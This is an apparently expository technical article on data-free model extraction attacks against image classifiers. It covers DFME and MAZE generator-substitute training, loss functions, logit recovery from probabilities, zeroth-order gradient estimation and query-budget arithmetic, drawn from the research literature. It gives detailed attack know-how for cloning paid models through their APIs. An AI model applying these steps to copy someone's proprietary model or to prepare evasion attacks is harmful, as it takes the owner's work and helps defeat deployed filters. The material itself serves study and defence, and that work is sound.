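# Training a generator to synthesise queries for model extraction

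## Why copying a model may require invented queries

Model extraction, or model stealing, means copying a machine-learning model that one can use but cannot look inside. The attacker sends it inputs, records the outputs, and trains a second model to give the same outputs for the same inputs. The attacked model is called the victim (also target or teacher), and the copy is called the substitute (also clone or student). Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) counted 97 papers on stealing the behaviour of models, 47 of which attack image classifiers.

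The victim model is usually offered as a paid service. Amazon, Google and Microsoft let customers send inputs to a trained model over the internet, typically for a fee per query. According to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), such an interface returns outputs without revealing the model's architecture or its parameters, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Other victim models run on a customer's phone or other device. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) point out in *Data-Free Model Extraction* that an attacker can query these without paying.

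In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Florian Tramèr and colleagues carried out early attacks of this sort on two live services, BigML and Amazon. They worried that a copy would let people avoid paying for the service, expose private training data, and help people evade the model where it is used as a filter. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues sort the motives into theft and reconnaissance. A thief wants a working model for less than it cost to build. Someone doing reconnaissance wants a copy to practise on, for instance to craft adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that make a classifier go wrong. These are easier to make with full access to a model, and those that work on a faithful copy often work on the original too.

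Extraction attacks have since moved to larger targets, and *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces their development from the 2016 attacks to collecting outputs from commercial models through many accounts at once. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) divides the extraction of language models into four stages: acquiring queries, sending them to the victim, training the substitute, and evaluating it. The same stages apply to image classifiers, and inventing queries is part of the first stage.

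### What the attacker sees, and how to score a copy

A classifier first computes a score for each class, the logits. A function called softmax then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Services differ in how much of a model's output they return. A soft label gives the probability of every class, such as 0.70 cat, 0.25 dog and 0.05 truck, while a hard label gives only the most probable class, "cat". Jagielski and colleagues also list some options in between, such as the top few classes with their probabilities, and one that reveals more than soft labels, the raw logits.

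With inputs $x_1, \dots, x_m$ and the victim's answers $V(x_1), \dots, V(x_m)$ in hand, the attacker looks for substitute parameters $\theta$ that make the total error small. In the form that *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) gives, with slightly different symbols, that is

$$\theta^* \in \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^m \mathcal{L}\big(S_\theta(x_i), V(x_i)\big)$$

where $S_\theta$ is the substitute and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far its output lies from the victim's. Solving this is routine machine learning once the inputs are there. The attacker's difficulty is what to use for the $x_i$.

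The number of inputs $m$ cannot exceed the query budget, the total that the attacker may send. Queries cost money, and unusual traffic may alert the model's owner. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) calculates the cost of human labels for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles. Labelling the whole set costs about 2,400 dollars, and the photographs are practically free. A copy that takes 20 million queries therefore saves money only if each query costs less than 0.012 cents. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) lists Amazon's price for an online query as 0.01 cents, just under that limit, and Microsoft's as 0.05 cents, well over it.

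Two scores are in common use for the finished copy. Accuracy is the share of test inputs that the substitute classifies correctly. Fidelity is the share on which it gives the same answer as the victim, right or wrong. With $t_i$ for the true class of test input $x_i$, and with $S$ and $V$ now standing for the classes that the two models pick:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbb{1}[S(x_i) = t_i] \qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbb{1}[S(x_i) = V(x_i)]$$

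Many papers also report normalised accuracy, the substitute's accuracy divided by the victim's, so that readers can compare results on easy and hard tasks.

Suppose a test has ten images and the victim gets only image 10 wrong, labelling a cat as a dog. Three possible substitutes would score as follows.

| Substitute | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: also takes image 10 for a dog, otherwise correct | 90% | 1.00 | 100% |
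| B: correct on all ten | 100% | 1.11 | 90% |
| C: wrong on image 1 only | 90% | 1.00 | 80% |

A thief would prefer B. For reconnaissance, A is best because it reproduces the victim's mistake, and C is worst even though it is as accurate as A.

Accuracy and fidelity tend to be close in real tests. Using CIFAR-10's own training images and 4,000 queries, Jagielski and colleagues obtained a copy with 93.3% accuracy and 94.0% fidelity. A copy made by training probably cannot reach perfect fidelity. In another of their experiments, on small pictures of clothing, the attacker had the victim's exact training set, the same starting weights and the same order of training batches. The copy still agreed with the victim on only 93.7% of test images, because of small random effects in the hardware. On images of random noise, agreement fell to 65.7%.

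### Distillation without the teacher's data

The training step comes from knowledge distillation, which compresses a large network, the teacher, into a smaller one, the student. The owner runs the training images through the teacher and trains the student to reproduce the resulting probabilities, called soft labels. Soft labels contain more information than the correct class alone, so a probability of 0.25 for "dog" on a picture of a cat indicates that this cat looks somewhat like a dog. Practitioners often divide the logits by a number above one, the temperature, before applying softmax, which raises the small probabilities and makes such resemblances easier to learn. The student's architecture can be quite different from the teacher's, so an attacker can use the method without knowing how the victim is built. But the attacker lacks the training data and the access to the teacher's internals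 that the owner usually has. With that access, the owner can calculate how a small change to an input would change the output, whereas the attacker has to send another query to find out.

### Borrowed images and random noise

The obvious remedy for missing training data is to use another dataset. Truong and colleagues tested this on two ten-class victims, one trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers whose classes are the digits. They queried each victim with images from CIFAR-10, SVHN, CIFAR-100 (photographs of a hundred other kinds of object) and MNIST (grey handwritten digits), then trained a substitute on the soft labels. They used at most 50,000 distinct images from any dataset. To match the victims' input format, they rescaled the MNIST digits and repeated them across the three colour channels. They also sent random noise as a control.

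| Source of the queries | Copy of the CIFAR-10 victim (victim: 95.5%) | Copy of the SVHN victim (victim: 96.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2% (own data) | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.5% | not tested |
| SVHN | 66.6% | 96.3% (own data) |
| MNIST | 37.2% | 89.5% |
| Random noise | 10.0% | 84.1% |

The copy of the CIFAR-10 victim gets steadily worse as the query images become less like the original data, and with noise it does no better than guessing among ten classes. The good result with CIFAR-100 is less encouraging for an attacker than it looks, because both CIFAR sets come from the same larger collection of tiny photographs. Truong and colleagues also blended CIFAR-10 images with SVHN or MNIST images, and the copy's accuracy fell as the share of SVHN or MNIST rose.

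The SVHN victim was far easier to copy. Photographs of animals and vehicles worked almost as well as house numbers, and noise alone gave 84.1%. Truong and colleagues suspect that reading digits is an easier task, whose underlying features a network can learn even from random inputs. Two victims are too few to establish a rule, but it is plausible that the similarity between the queries and the victim's training data matters a great deal for hard tasks and little for easy ones. This is a problem for attackers, because the models most worth stealing are often those whose training data is rare or expensive.

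Closeness is only part of the explanation. Nayak, Mopuri and Chakraborty (2020) found in *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation* that a CIFAR-10 teacher assigns noise images very unevenly to its ten classes, so the student gets little information about the boundaries between the classes that rarely come up. The student reached 14% accuracy when distilled with unselected noise, 31% when the noise was selected so that every class came up about equally often, and 67% when the selected images were also randomly altered during training (augmentation).

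*What Makes a Good Dataset for Knowledge Distillation?* (Frank and Davis, 2024) reports the same effect with a stronger teacher, which had 95.5% accuracy. Students trained on class-balanced noise reached 69%. Students trained on shader images, which are abstract patterns from computer-graphics programs that resemble no CIFAR-10 photograph, reached 94%. Real photographs of aircraft gave 11%, because the teacher put almost all of them into very few classes. The 10.0% in the table above is therefore partly the result of a poor choice of noise, and queries need to cover all the victim's classes and vary within each.

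In these distillation experiments, however, the teacher's answers cost nothing. An attacker pays for every query, including noise images that fall into a class that already has too many. Each altered version of an image is also a new query, so Frank and Davis's 400 training passes over 50,000 images would require 20 million queries. Without alterations, their result with shader images dropped to 32%.

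Shafran and colleagues studied attackers who have some of the real data. A copy trained by querying the CIFAR-10 victim with only a tenth of its training images reached 79%, and one trained with half of them reached 92%. But human labels for those images worked about as well as the victim's answers, so the victim was little more than a labelling service. They argue that an attacker without such data needs a very large number of queries to compensate, and they conclude that the practical threat is often exaggerated. Their argument is strong for CIFAR-10, where anyone can collect photographs and have them labelled cheaply, but weaker for data such as medical images, where they acknowledge that both the data and the labels are likely to be expensive.

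### What makes a query informative

A query is informative if its answer improves the substitute. If the victim has already put 999 noise images into one class, a thousandth in that class will barely change the substitute. Whether a query is informative therefore depends on what the substitute has already learned, and an image that is useful early in the attack may be useless later. A fixed collection of borrowed images cannot adapt as the substitute learns.

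In active learning, a branch of machine learning, the learner picks the examples it wants labelled. Chandrasekaran and colleagues showed that model extraction closely matches this setting. In their simplest example, the inputs are numbers on a line, and a hidden threshold separates two classes. Suppose the numbers lie between 0 and 1 and the attacker wants to locate the threshold to within 0.001. With numbers drawn at random, this takes on the order of a thousand labels. An attacker who asks about 0.5, then about 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer, and so on, halves the remaining interval each time and needs only ten. In general, for a precision of $\varepsilon$, the number of queries falls from roughly $1/\varepsilon$ to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

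Many active learners may only choose from naturally occurring examples. In query synthesis, which Chandrasekaran and colleagues consider the right model for extraction, the learner can make up any input. People find made-up inputs awkward to label, but a classifier returns a label for any input in the right format. An algorithm that learns a type of model from synthesised queries can therefore extract a model of that type with the same number of queries. For classifiers with flat boundaries, nine cents' worth of Amazon queries was enough in most cases. For kernel support vector machines, which can have curved boundaries, Chandrasekaran and colleagues drew a batch of random points, computed the current substitute model's score for each, and sent the victim only the point closest to the substitute's boundary.

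This is hard to extend to photographs, because a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers and there is no single threshold to bisect. Shafran and colleagues estimate that a random image falls in the region that matters for a CIFAR-10 victim about once in ten million tries, so picking the best of a random batch is unlikely to help much. Jagielski and colleagues proved that no method can efficiently make an exact copy of every network, because some networks, even shallow ones, require a number of queries exponential in their width. For ordinary copying by training, they assumed that the attacker had natural images, but they expected progress in generative modelling to remove that need.

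In a data-free attack, the attacker starts with none of the victim's training data and no similar dataset. Oliynyk and colleagues found that some papers call an attack data-free only if no real image is used at any stage, while others require only that the substitute model never trains on one.

Data-free attacks on image classifiers commonly get their queries from a generator, a neural network that turns a list of random numbers into an image. The attacker can produce unlimited new images by supplying new random numbers. Training can push those images towards any property the attacker can measure. Truong and colleagues chose disagreement, a numerical distance between the victim's output and the substitute's on the same image.

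## The contest between generator and substitute

Raising disagreement is only half of the method, because the substitute must also learn from the images on which it differs from the victim. Truong and colleagues put both halves into one objective:

$$\min_{S} \max_{G} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)} \big[ \mathcal{L}\big(V(G(z)),\, S(G(z))\big) \big]$$

Here $z$ is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution, $G(z)$ is the image that the generator $G$ makes from it, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the disagreement between the victim's output and the substitute's output on that image. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all possible $z$. The attacker adjusts the parameters of $G$ to make this average larger and the parameters of the substitute $S$ to make it smaller. The victim $V$ does not change.

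The paper's equation correctly has the generator maximise the disagreement and the substitute minimise it, but one sentence in the paper swaps the two roles, and Truong (2021) repeats the error in a master's thesis, *Protecting Model Confidentiality for Machine Learning as a Service*. The paper's pseudocode also subtracts the gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter) in both updates, which taken literally would make both networks reduce the disagreement. The generator's loss has to be the negative of the disagreement, which is how Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020) write it in *MAZE*, a closely related attack.

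### Distillation with an open teacher

Before the contest was used for extraction, two groups proposed it in 2019 for knowledge distillation when the teacher's training data is unavailable, perhaps because the data is private or too large to share. Their teacher was open, meaning they could compute gradients through it.

In *Zero-shot Knowledge Transfer via Adversarial Belief Matching*, Micaelli and Storkey (2019) began each round with a batch of random numbers. They updated the generator once to raise the disagreement between student and teacher, then trained the student for ten steps on the resulting batch of images. The extra student steps bring the student closer to the teacher on those images, so in the next round the generator can raise the disagreement more by producing different ones.

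They illustrated the process on a toy problem with three classes of points in a plane. They moved the query points directly, without a generator, starting far from the real data. The points travelled along the teacher's decision boundaries, the lines where its predicted class changes, because the student was most often wrong there. Once the student's boundaries lined up with the teacher's, some points moved away and reached isolated pockets of a class elsewhere. After a few steps, the two sets of boundaries looked the same.

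Images have far more dimensions than a plane, and most possible images are meaningless, but the contest with the student should steer the generator away from these. Micaelli and Storkey pointed out that networks trained on CIFAR-10 classify uniform noise almost entirely as birds or frogs. A student quickly learns to copy such a predictable answer, which leaves little disagreement for the generator to exploit. In their experiments, the generated images spread almost evenly over the ten classes, whereas unselected noise in the work of Nayak and colleagues did not. The teacher gave its top class a probability of about 0.8 on average and the student only about 0.3, which suggests that the images lay near the student's boundaries.

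A small student reached 83.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without any real images, and a larger one reached 89.7%, compared with 94.7% for the teacher. On SVHN the small student reached 94.1%, compared with 95.9% for distillation on the full training set. Micaelli and Storkey also trained the student to imitate the teacher's internal layers, which an attacker could not access. Without that, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by about two points on average.

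They also tested how well the student had learned the teacher's boundaries near real images. They altered a test image in small steps until the student's answer moved to another class, and recorded how far the teacher's probability for that class moved with it. On CIFAR-10 the two probabilities differed by 0.22 on average, compared with 0.68 for a student distilled on real photographs. On SVHN the differences were 0.09 and 0.64. A copy trained on generated images can therefore be useful for reconnaissance, because it can follow the original's boundaries more closely than one trained on real data, even when it is slightly less accurate.

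Fang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Data-Free Adversarial Distillation*, arrived at nearly the same contest by a different argument. Ideally, they would minimise the average disagreement over every possible image, $\mathcal{D}^*$, but there are far too many images to compute it. Suppose instead that a generator produces only hard images, on which teacher and student differ more than average. The average disagreement on these, $\mathcal{D}^h$, must be larger:

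$$\mathcal{D}^h > \mathcal{D}^*$$

Reducing $\mathcal{D}^h$ thus lowers an upper bound on $\mathcal{D}^*$. This bound holds only while the images are hard for the student. As the student trains, it learns to handle them, so the generator has to keep changing.

Nearly all possible images are noise, so a low average disagreement over all of them is weak evidence that the student matches the teacher on photographs, on which people judge it. The inequality also fails if the generator stops finding hard images that exist, and the true disagreement could then be larger than the measured one. The case for the method therefore rests on experiments. With a CIFAR-10 teacher of 95.5% accuracy, Fang and colleagues obtained a student with 93.3%, close to the 93.9% they got by distilling on the real data. On CIFAR-100 the gap was wider, at 67.7% against 73.3%.

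They trained the student for five steps per generator step and found that the ratio mattered. With too many student steps, the student fits images that may not yet be useful, which biases it. If the student learns too slowly, the generator starts producing abnormal images on which the two networks give very different outputs, and the training data then shifts abruptly from round to round.

### A moving target

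Truong and colleagues modelled their set-up on generative adversarial networks, or GANs, a method whose goal is a trained generator that produces realistic images. A GAN also pairs the generator with an opponent, but the opponent is a discriminator, a network that learns to tell real photographs from generated images. Training the generator to produce images that the discriminator misclassifies as real makes them resemble the photographs. The photographs do not change during training, so the generator has a fixed distribution to approach.

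A data-free attack uses no photographs. The victim and the substitute together take the discriminator's place, and an image scores well if their outputs on it are far apart. Truong and colleagues write that the generator "chases a moving target". If the substitute confuses cats with dogs, for example, images near the victim's border between the two classes score well, and training pushes the generator to produce them. After a few updates the substitute classifies such images correctly, and they score badly even though the victim's answers to them have not changed. When the budget runs out, the attacker keeps the substitute and can discard the generator.

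Fang and colleagues froze a finished generator and trained a student on its images alone, which gives some idea of how much changing the generator during training contributes. The task was to label every pixel of a road scene, scored by the overlap between predicted and correct regions. This student scored 0.460, compared with 0.535 for a student trained alongside the changing generator and 0.594 for the teacher. The frozen generator was still a good source of training images, but a worse one than the changing generator.

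### One round of the attack

Truong and colleagues call their attack Data-Free Model Extraction, or DFME. The victim is a ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer image classifier, and the substitute is the 18-layer version. The attacker only has to choose a substitute large enough for the task. The generator is small, with three convolutional layers, the usual building block of image networks.

1. The attacker draws 256 lists of random numbers, and the generator turns each into an image.
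2. The attacker sends the images to the victim and also runs them through the substitute, which gives two predictions per image.
3. The attacker computes the loss, that is, the disagreement between the two predictions.
4. The attacker updates the generator once, in the direction that increases the loss.
5. The attacker draws new random numbers, makes 256 new images with the updated generator, obtains the victim's answers, and updates the substitute to reduce the loss. This step happens five times, each time with new images.

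The attacker updates the substitute by ordinary distillation, treating the victim's answers as fixed targets because they don't depend on the substitute's parameters. Updating the generator is harder because it changes the images, which changes the victim's output as well as the substitute's. The attacker estimates how the victim's output changes by querying a slightly altered copy of each image.

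A round therefore uses 512 queries on the generator and 1,280 on the substitute, for a total of 1,792. A budget of 20 million queries allows about 11,000 rounds, and 71% of the queries train the substitute directly. Micaelli and Storkey reused one batch for all ten student steps. DFME uses fresh images at every substitute step, which gives the substitute more variety but requires more queries.

The attacker must choose how many times to update the generator and the substitute in each round. More generator updates produce harder images sooner, but the queries are wasted if the substitute is trained on too few of those images.

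### Two measures of disagreement

The same loss $\mathcal{L}$ trains both networks in DFME, so the choice of loss affects both sides of the contest. An obvious candidate is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL, which is common in distillation. For a victim that gives probabilities $V_i$ and a substitute that gives $S_i$ over $K$ classes, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} V_i \log \frac{V_i}{S_i}$$

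KL is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal, and becomes very large when the substitute gives almost no probability to a class to which the victim gives a high probability. Micaelli and Storkey wanted this property because it encourages the student to spread its probability over many classes, which makes it harder for the generator to find images on which the student is confidently wrong. When they swapped the roles of teacher and student in the formula, or used a symmetric variant of KL, the student's accuracy dropped significantly. Kariyappa and colleagues also use KL in their attack.

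Fang and colleagues rejected KL divergence. They argued that its gradients decay as the student converges on the generated images, so the generator stops learning, which they called a "dying minmax game". They compared KL, the mean squared error, the mean absolute error, and a combination of the two errors on CIFAR-10. The mean absolute error gave the most accurate student.

Truong and colleagues followed them and used the $\ell_1$ distance, the sum of the absolute differences (the mean absolute error is the same sum divided by the number of classes). They applied it to the logits, with $v_i$ for the victim's and $s_i$ for the substitute's:

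$$\mathcal{L}_{\ell_1} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} |v_i - s_i|$$

### Recovering the victim's logits

Most services return probabilities and keep the logits to themselves, so DFME has to work backwards. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

$$\log V_i = v_i - \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{v_j}$$

The last term does not depend on the class $i$. For any one image, the log-probabilities are therefore the logits shifted by a constant, but the constant differs from image to image and the attacker cannot see it. Truong and colleagues remove it by subtracting the mean log-probability:

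$$v_i^* = \log V_i - \frac{1}{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \log V_j = v_i - \frac{1}{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} v_j$$

The shift appears in every log-probability and in their mean, so subtracting the mean cancels it and leaves each logit minus the average logit. For a victim that outputs $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$, the log-probabilities are $(-0.357, -1.609, -2.303)$ and their mean is $-1.423$, so the recovered logits are $(1.066, -0.187, -0.880)$.

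The recovered logits equal the true logits only if the victim's logits average zero on each image. Truong and colleagues checked this on three victim architectures whose true logits they could access. The average was at most about 0.00002 in magnitude, while individual logits are around one or more. The recovered logits were off by similarly tiny amounts, whereas plain log-probabilities were off by 3.9 to 5.0. Ordinary training probably explains the near-zero average. It raises the correct class's logit by as much as it lowers the others combined, which leaves the average unchanged, and a routine penalty on large parameters shrinks the network's initial average. A victim trained differently might not have a near-zero average.

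The assumption does not have to be true for the substitute to copy the victim, because softmax gives the same probabilities when every logit moves by the same amount. A substitute that matched the recovered logits perfectly would reproduce the victim's probabilities whatever the true average was, and so would one that matched the plain log-probabilities. The log-probabilities are harder to learn, however, because they include a shift that varies from image to image and has no effect on the probabilities. For example, a ten-class victim that is very sure of one image might give it a logit of 9 for one class and $-1$ for the other nine. Its log-probabilities are these logits shifted down by about 9. When the victim is completely undecided about an image and all its logits are zero, the shift is only 2.3.

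Logit recovery requires a probability for every class, which the threat model in Truong's thesis assumes. It cannot be done against a service that returns only the top class. Coarse rounding would also cause problems, since a probability rounded to zero has no logarithm.

### Why the gradients of KL fade

A small example shows how the two losses behave as the substitute improves. Let the victim answer $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ on some image. Early in the attack the substitute answers $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$, and later $(0.69, 0.205, 0.105)$. For the early substitute,

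$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = 0.7 \log\tfrac{0.7}{0.5} + 0.2 \log\tfrac{0.2}{0.3} + 0.1 \log\tfrac{0.1}{0.2} \approx 0.085$$

The $\ell_1$ distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' centred log-probabilities. These are $(1.066, -0.187, -0.880)$ for the victim, as before, and $(0.476, -0.035, -0.441)$ for the early substitute, so the distance is about 1.18.

| Loss | Early substitute | Later substitute | Reduction |
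|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.085 | 0.00025 | about 330-fold |
| $\ell_1$ on centred log-probabilities | 1.18 | 0.068 | about 17-fold |

When the two distributions nearly match, KL shrinks roughly with the square of the gap between them, while the $\ell_1$ distance shrinks in proportion to it. This is why 330 is roughly 17 squared (289).

Training depends on the slope of the loss, however, and not on its size. The generator needs the slope with respect to the image $x$, because that determines how the image should change. With $\nabla_x$ for this slope, and a substitute that is close to the victim, Truong and colleagues' derivation for KL comes to

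$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} \approx \sum_i \delta_i \, \nabla_x (V_i - S_i), \qquad \delta_i = \frac{V_i}{S_i} - 1$$

and for the $\ell_1$ distance

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{\ell_1} = \sum_i \sigma_i \, \nabla_x (v_i - s_i), \qquad \sigma_i = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } v_i > s_i \\ -1 & \text{if } v_i < s_i \end{cases}$$

Both gradients are weighted sums of the differences between the two networks' slopes. In the KL gradient, the weight $\delta_i$ is the relative error of the substitute's probability. For the three classes, these weights shrink from $(0.40, -0.33, -0.50)$ with the early substitute to $(0.014, -0.024, -0.048)$ with the later one. The $\ell_1$ weights $\sigma_i$ are $(1, -1, -1)$ in both cases, because each is only the sign of the error.

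From this, Truong and colleagues hypothesise that the KL gradient becomes much smaller than the $\ell_1$ gradient as the substitute approaches the victim. They support this by comparing the two sums term by term and proving that the step from logits to probabilities cannot lengthen a gradient. They say a full proof seems impossible without further assumptions about the data or about how the substitute converges. The argument is incomplete because the terms in each sum are vectors, and long vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel. The differences between the slopes can also shrink, since a good copy of the victim tends to have similar slopes.

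Measurements on CIFAR-10 agree with the hypothesis. The gradients of both the KL and $\ell_1$ losses shrank as the substitute improved, but the $\ell_1$ gradients shrank more slowly and by less. The substitute also learned more slowly with KL and levelled off earlier.

Truong and colleagues also hypothesise that small gradients are what harms the copy, but this is less certain. They train the generator with Adam, an optimiser that divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes, so it would largely compensate if all gradients shrank by the same factor. The damage may come partly from something else, such as estimation errors that grow relative to the true gradient as it shrinks, or the different weights that KL gives to the classes.

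### How much the loss changed the copies

Truong and colleagues ran DFME with three versions of the loss. The percentages in the table are the substitute's accuracy on real test images, with normalised accuracy in brackets.

| Loss | CIFAR-10, 20 million queries (victim: 95.5%) | SVHN, 2 million queries (victim: 96.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ on recovered logits | 88.1% (0.92) | 95.2% (0.99) |
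| KL | 76.7% (0.80) | 84.7% (0.88) |
| $\ell_1$ on uncorrected log-probabilities | 73.2% (0.77) | 94.4% (0.98) |

On CIFAR-10, replacing KL with the $\ell_1$ distance gained 11 points when combined with logit recovery, but on uncorrected log-probabilities the $\ell_1$ distance did worse than KL. On SVHN, logit recovery added less than a point, and KL clearly did worst. Its 84.7% is barely above the 84.1% that Truong and colleagues had obtained from random noise under a different training schedule, so the generator seems to have added almost nothing with KL.

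The best CIFAR-10 copy is still well below the accuracy possible with an open teacher. Fang and colleagues reached 93.3% with networks of the same sizes and an equally accurate teacher, so a closed victim and a limited budget lower accuracy by about five points. Raising the budget to 30 million queries brought DFME to 89.9%. That is far above the 66.6% that Truong and colleagues got from images of house numbers, but below the 93.5% they got from CIFAR-100 photographs, so an attacker who has closely related images does better to use them.

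The table gives single figures without error margins, and the budgets leave out the queries an attacker would spend on finding good settings. Truong and colleagues report preliminary signs that accuracy is sensitive to those settings, whereas Micaelli and Storkey had found that halving or doubling most settings made no difference with an open teacher. If DFME's settings suited the $\ell_1$ distance better than KL, some of the 11-point difference may come from tuning. Kariyappa and colleagues report 89.85% on CIFAR-10 with KL and 30 million queries, against a somewhat weaker victim. But Truong and colleagues rebuilt that attack and reached only 45.6% with 20 million queries.

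Another difficulty is that changing the loss in DFME changes it for both networks at once, so the comparison does not show which of them KL harms. A later attack, *DisGUIDE* (Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues, 2023), trains its substitutes with cross-entropy, which gives them the same updates as KL because the two losses differ only by a term that depends on the victim alone. It reached 94.0% on CIFAR-10 with 20 million queries. Its generator, however, learns from the spread between two substitutes' probabilities, which is proportional to their absolute difference. *DisGUIDE* also differs from DFME in other ways, including extra training on stored queries, so it does not isolate the effect of the loss. But it shows that KL need not prevent a substitute from learning well, which makes the generator the more likely source of the trouble in DFME.

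## Training the generator without the victim's gradients

Whichever loss the attacker chooses, updating the generator requires the slope of that loss with respect to the generator's parameters $\theta_G$. The parameters affect the loss only through the image $x = G(z)$, so the chain rule splits the gradient into two factors:

$$\nabla_{\theta_G} \mathcal{L} = \left(\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta_G}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_x \mathcal{L}$$

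The attacker owns the generator and can compute the first factor by backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out slopes layer by layer from a network's output back to its parameters. The second factor has one part for each model:

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^K \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial V_i} \nabla_x V_i + \sum_{i=1}^K \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial S_i} \nabla_x S_i$$

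The attacker knows everything here except $\nabla_x V_i$, which describes how the victim's probability for class $i$ changes with each pixel value. Backpropagation would give this too if the attacker had access to the victim's weights.

### Estimating a slope from answers

Zeroth-order gradient estimation estimates a function's slope from its values alone. The simplest version changes one input number slightly, queries again, and divides the change in the loss by the change in the input. Repeating this for every number in a CIFAR-10 image would take 3,072 extra queries. With batches of 256 images, a budget of 20 million queries would run out after about 25 generator updates, leaving none for training the substitute.

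Applying the same method directly to the generator would be worse still, because it has millions of parameters. Kariyappa and colleagues therefore estimate only the slope with respect to the image, $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$, and then backpropagate the estimate through the generator. They also save queries by changing all the pixels at once, in a few random directions:

$$\hat{\nabla}_x \mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} d \, \frac{\mathcal{L}(x + \epsilon u_i) - \mathcal{L}(x)}{\epsilon} \, u_i$$

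In this forward-difference formula, $d$ is the number of values in the image (3,072), each $u_i$ is a random direction of length one, $m$ is the number of directions, and $\epsilon$ is the step size. The fraction measures how steeply the loss rises along $u_i$. Multiplying it by $u_i$ and averaging over all possible directions gives the true gradient divided by $d$, so the formula multiplies by $d$.

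Suppose an image had only two pixels and the true slope was $(3, 1)$. Along the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ the loss rises by 2.6 per unit of distance, which gives the estimate $2 \times 2.6 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3.12, 4.16)$. Along $(0.8, -0.6)$ it rises by 1.8, which gives $(2.88, -2.16)$. Both estimates are poor, but their average is exactly $(3, 1)$, because the slope of a two-pixel image is the sum of its components along any two perpendicular directions.

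Ten directions cover very little of a space with 3,072 dimensions. A single random direction typically makes an angle of about 89 degrees with the true slope, and averaging ten estimates reduces this only to about 87 degrees. The estimate is mostly noise, with a small component in the right direction.

The victim may accept only pixel values between $-1$ and $1$, and a step in a random direction could go outside this range. The generator's last layer applies the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which maps any number into the range. MAZE and DFME therefore take their steps on $x_p$, the image before tanh is applied. One generator update in MAZE goes as follows.

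1. The attacker generates 128 images, keeps the unsqueezed version $x_p$ of each, and computes the loss on the finished images $x = \tanh(x_p)$.
2. For each image, the attacker picks ten random directions $u_i$ and sends the victim ten altered images, $\tanh(x_p + 0.001\,u_i)$.
3. The attacker puts the ten changes in the loss into the formula, which gives an estimated slope for each image.
4. The attacker backpropagates these estimates through the rest of the generator and updates its parameters.

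The attacker then trains the substitute on five new batches, followed by ten batches of stored queries (experience replay), which cost nothing.

The altered images are almost identical to the originals. A step of 0.001 spread over 3,072 values changes each value by about 0.00002, while neighbouring brightness levels in an 8-bit image file are about 0.008 apart on this scale. Saving the altered image in such a file would round away nearly all of the change. The published attack therefore suits a victim that accepts unrounded numbers. An attacker would probably need much larger steps against a service that accepts only 8-bit image files, and larger steps make the estimate less accurate.

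### What the estimates cost

Each generator update needs $m + 1$ queries per image, one for the original and $m$ for the altered copies. Each substitute update needs one. With batches of $B$ images, $N_G$ generator updates and $N_C$ substitute updates, a round costs

$$B\,\big(N_G(m+1) + N_C\big)$$

queries. Kariyappa and colleagues use $B = 128$, $N_G = 1$, $N_C = 5$ and $m = 10$, so a round of MAZE costs $128 \times (11 + 5) = 2{,}048$ queries. DFME uses a single direction and batches of 256, which gives the 1,792 queries described earlier.

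The share of queries that trains the substitute is

$$r = \frac{N_C}{N_C + (m+1)N_G}$$

With one generator update for every five substitute updates, 71% of the queries give the substitute new images if the generator update uses one direction, and 31% if it uses ten. MAZE uses ten, so its 30 million queries provide only 9.4 million new images, while DFME uses one and provides 14.3 million with 20 million queries. The extra directions help only if they improve the generator enough to make up for the lost training images.

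### How accurate the estimate has to be

Kariyappa and colleagues measured the effect of estimation errors by repeating MAZE with the victim's true gradients in the generator updates. They used reduced query budgets: 1.25 million each for SVHN and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing), 10 million for GTSRB (photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes), and 20 million for CIFAR-10. True gradients raised the substitute's accuracy by 3.8 points on average. With 30 million queries, the difference was negligible.

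They also tried 1, 5, 10 and 20 directions at the same reduced budgets. On Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, fewer directions gave better copies. On GTSRB, accuracy rose as they went from 20 directions to 5, then fell at 1. On CIFAR-10, 10 directions did better than 20, but fewer than 10 made the copy worse. Harder tasks thus seemed to need better gradient estimates.

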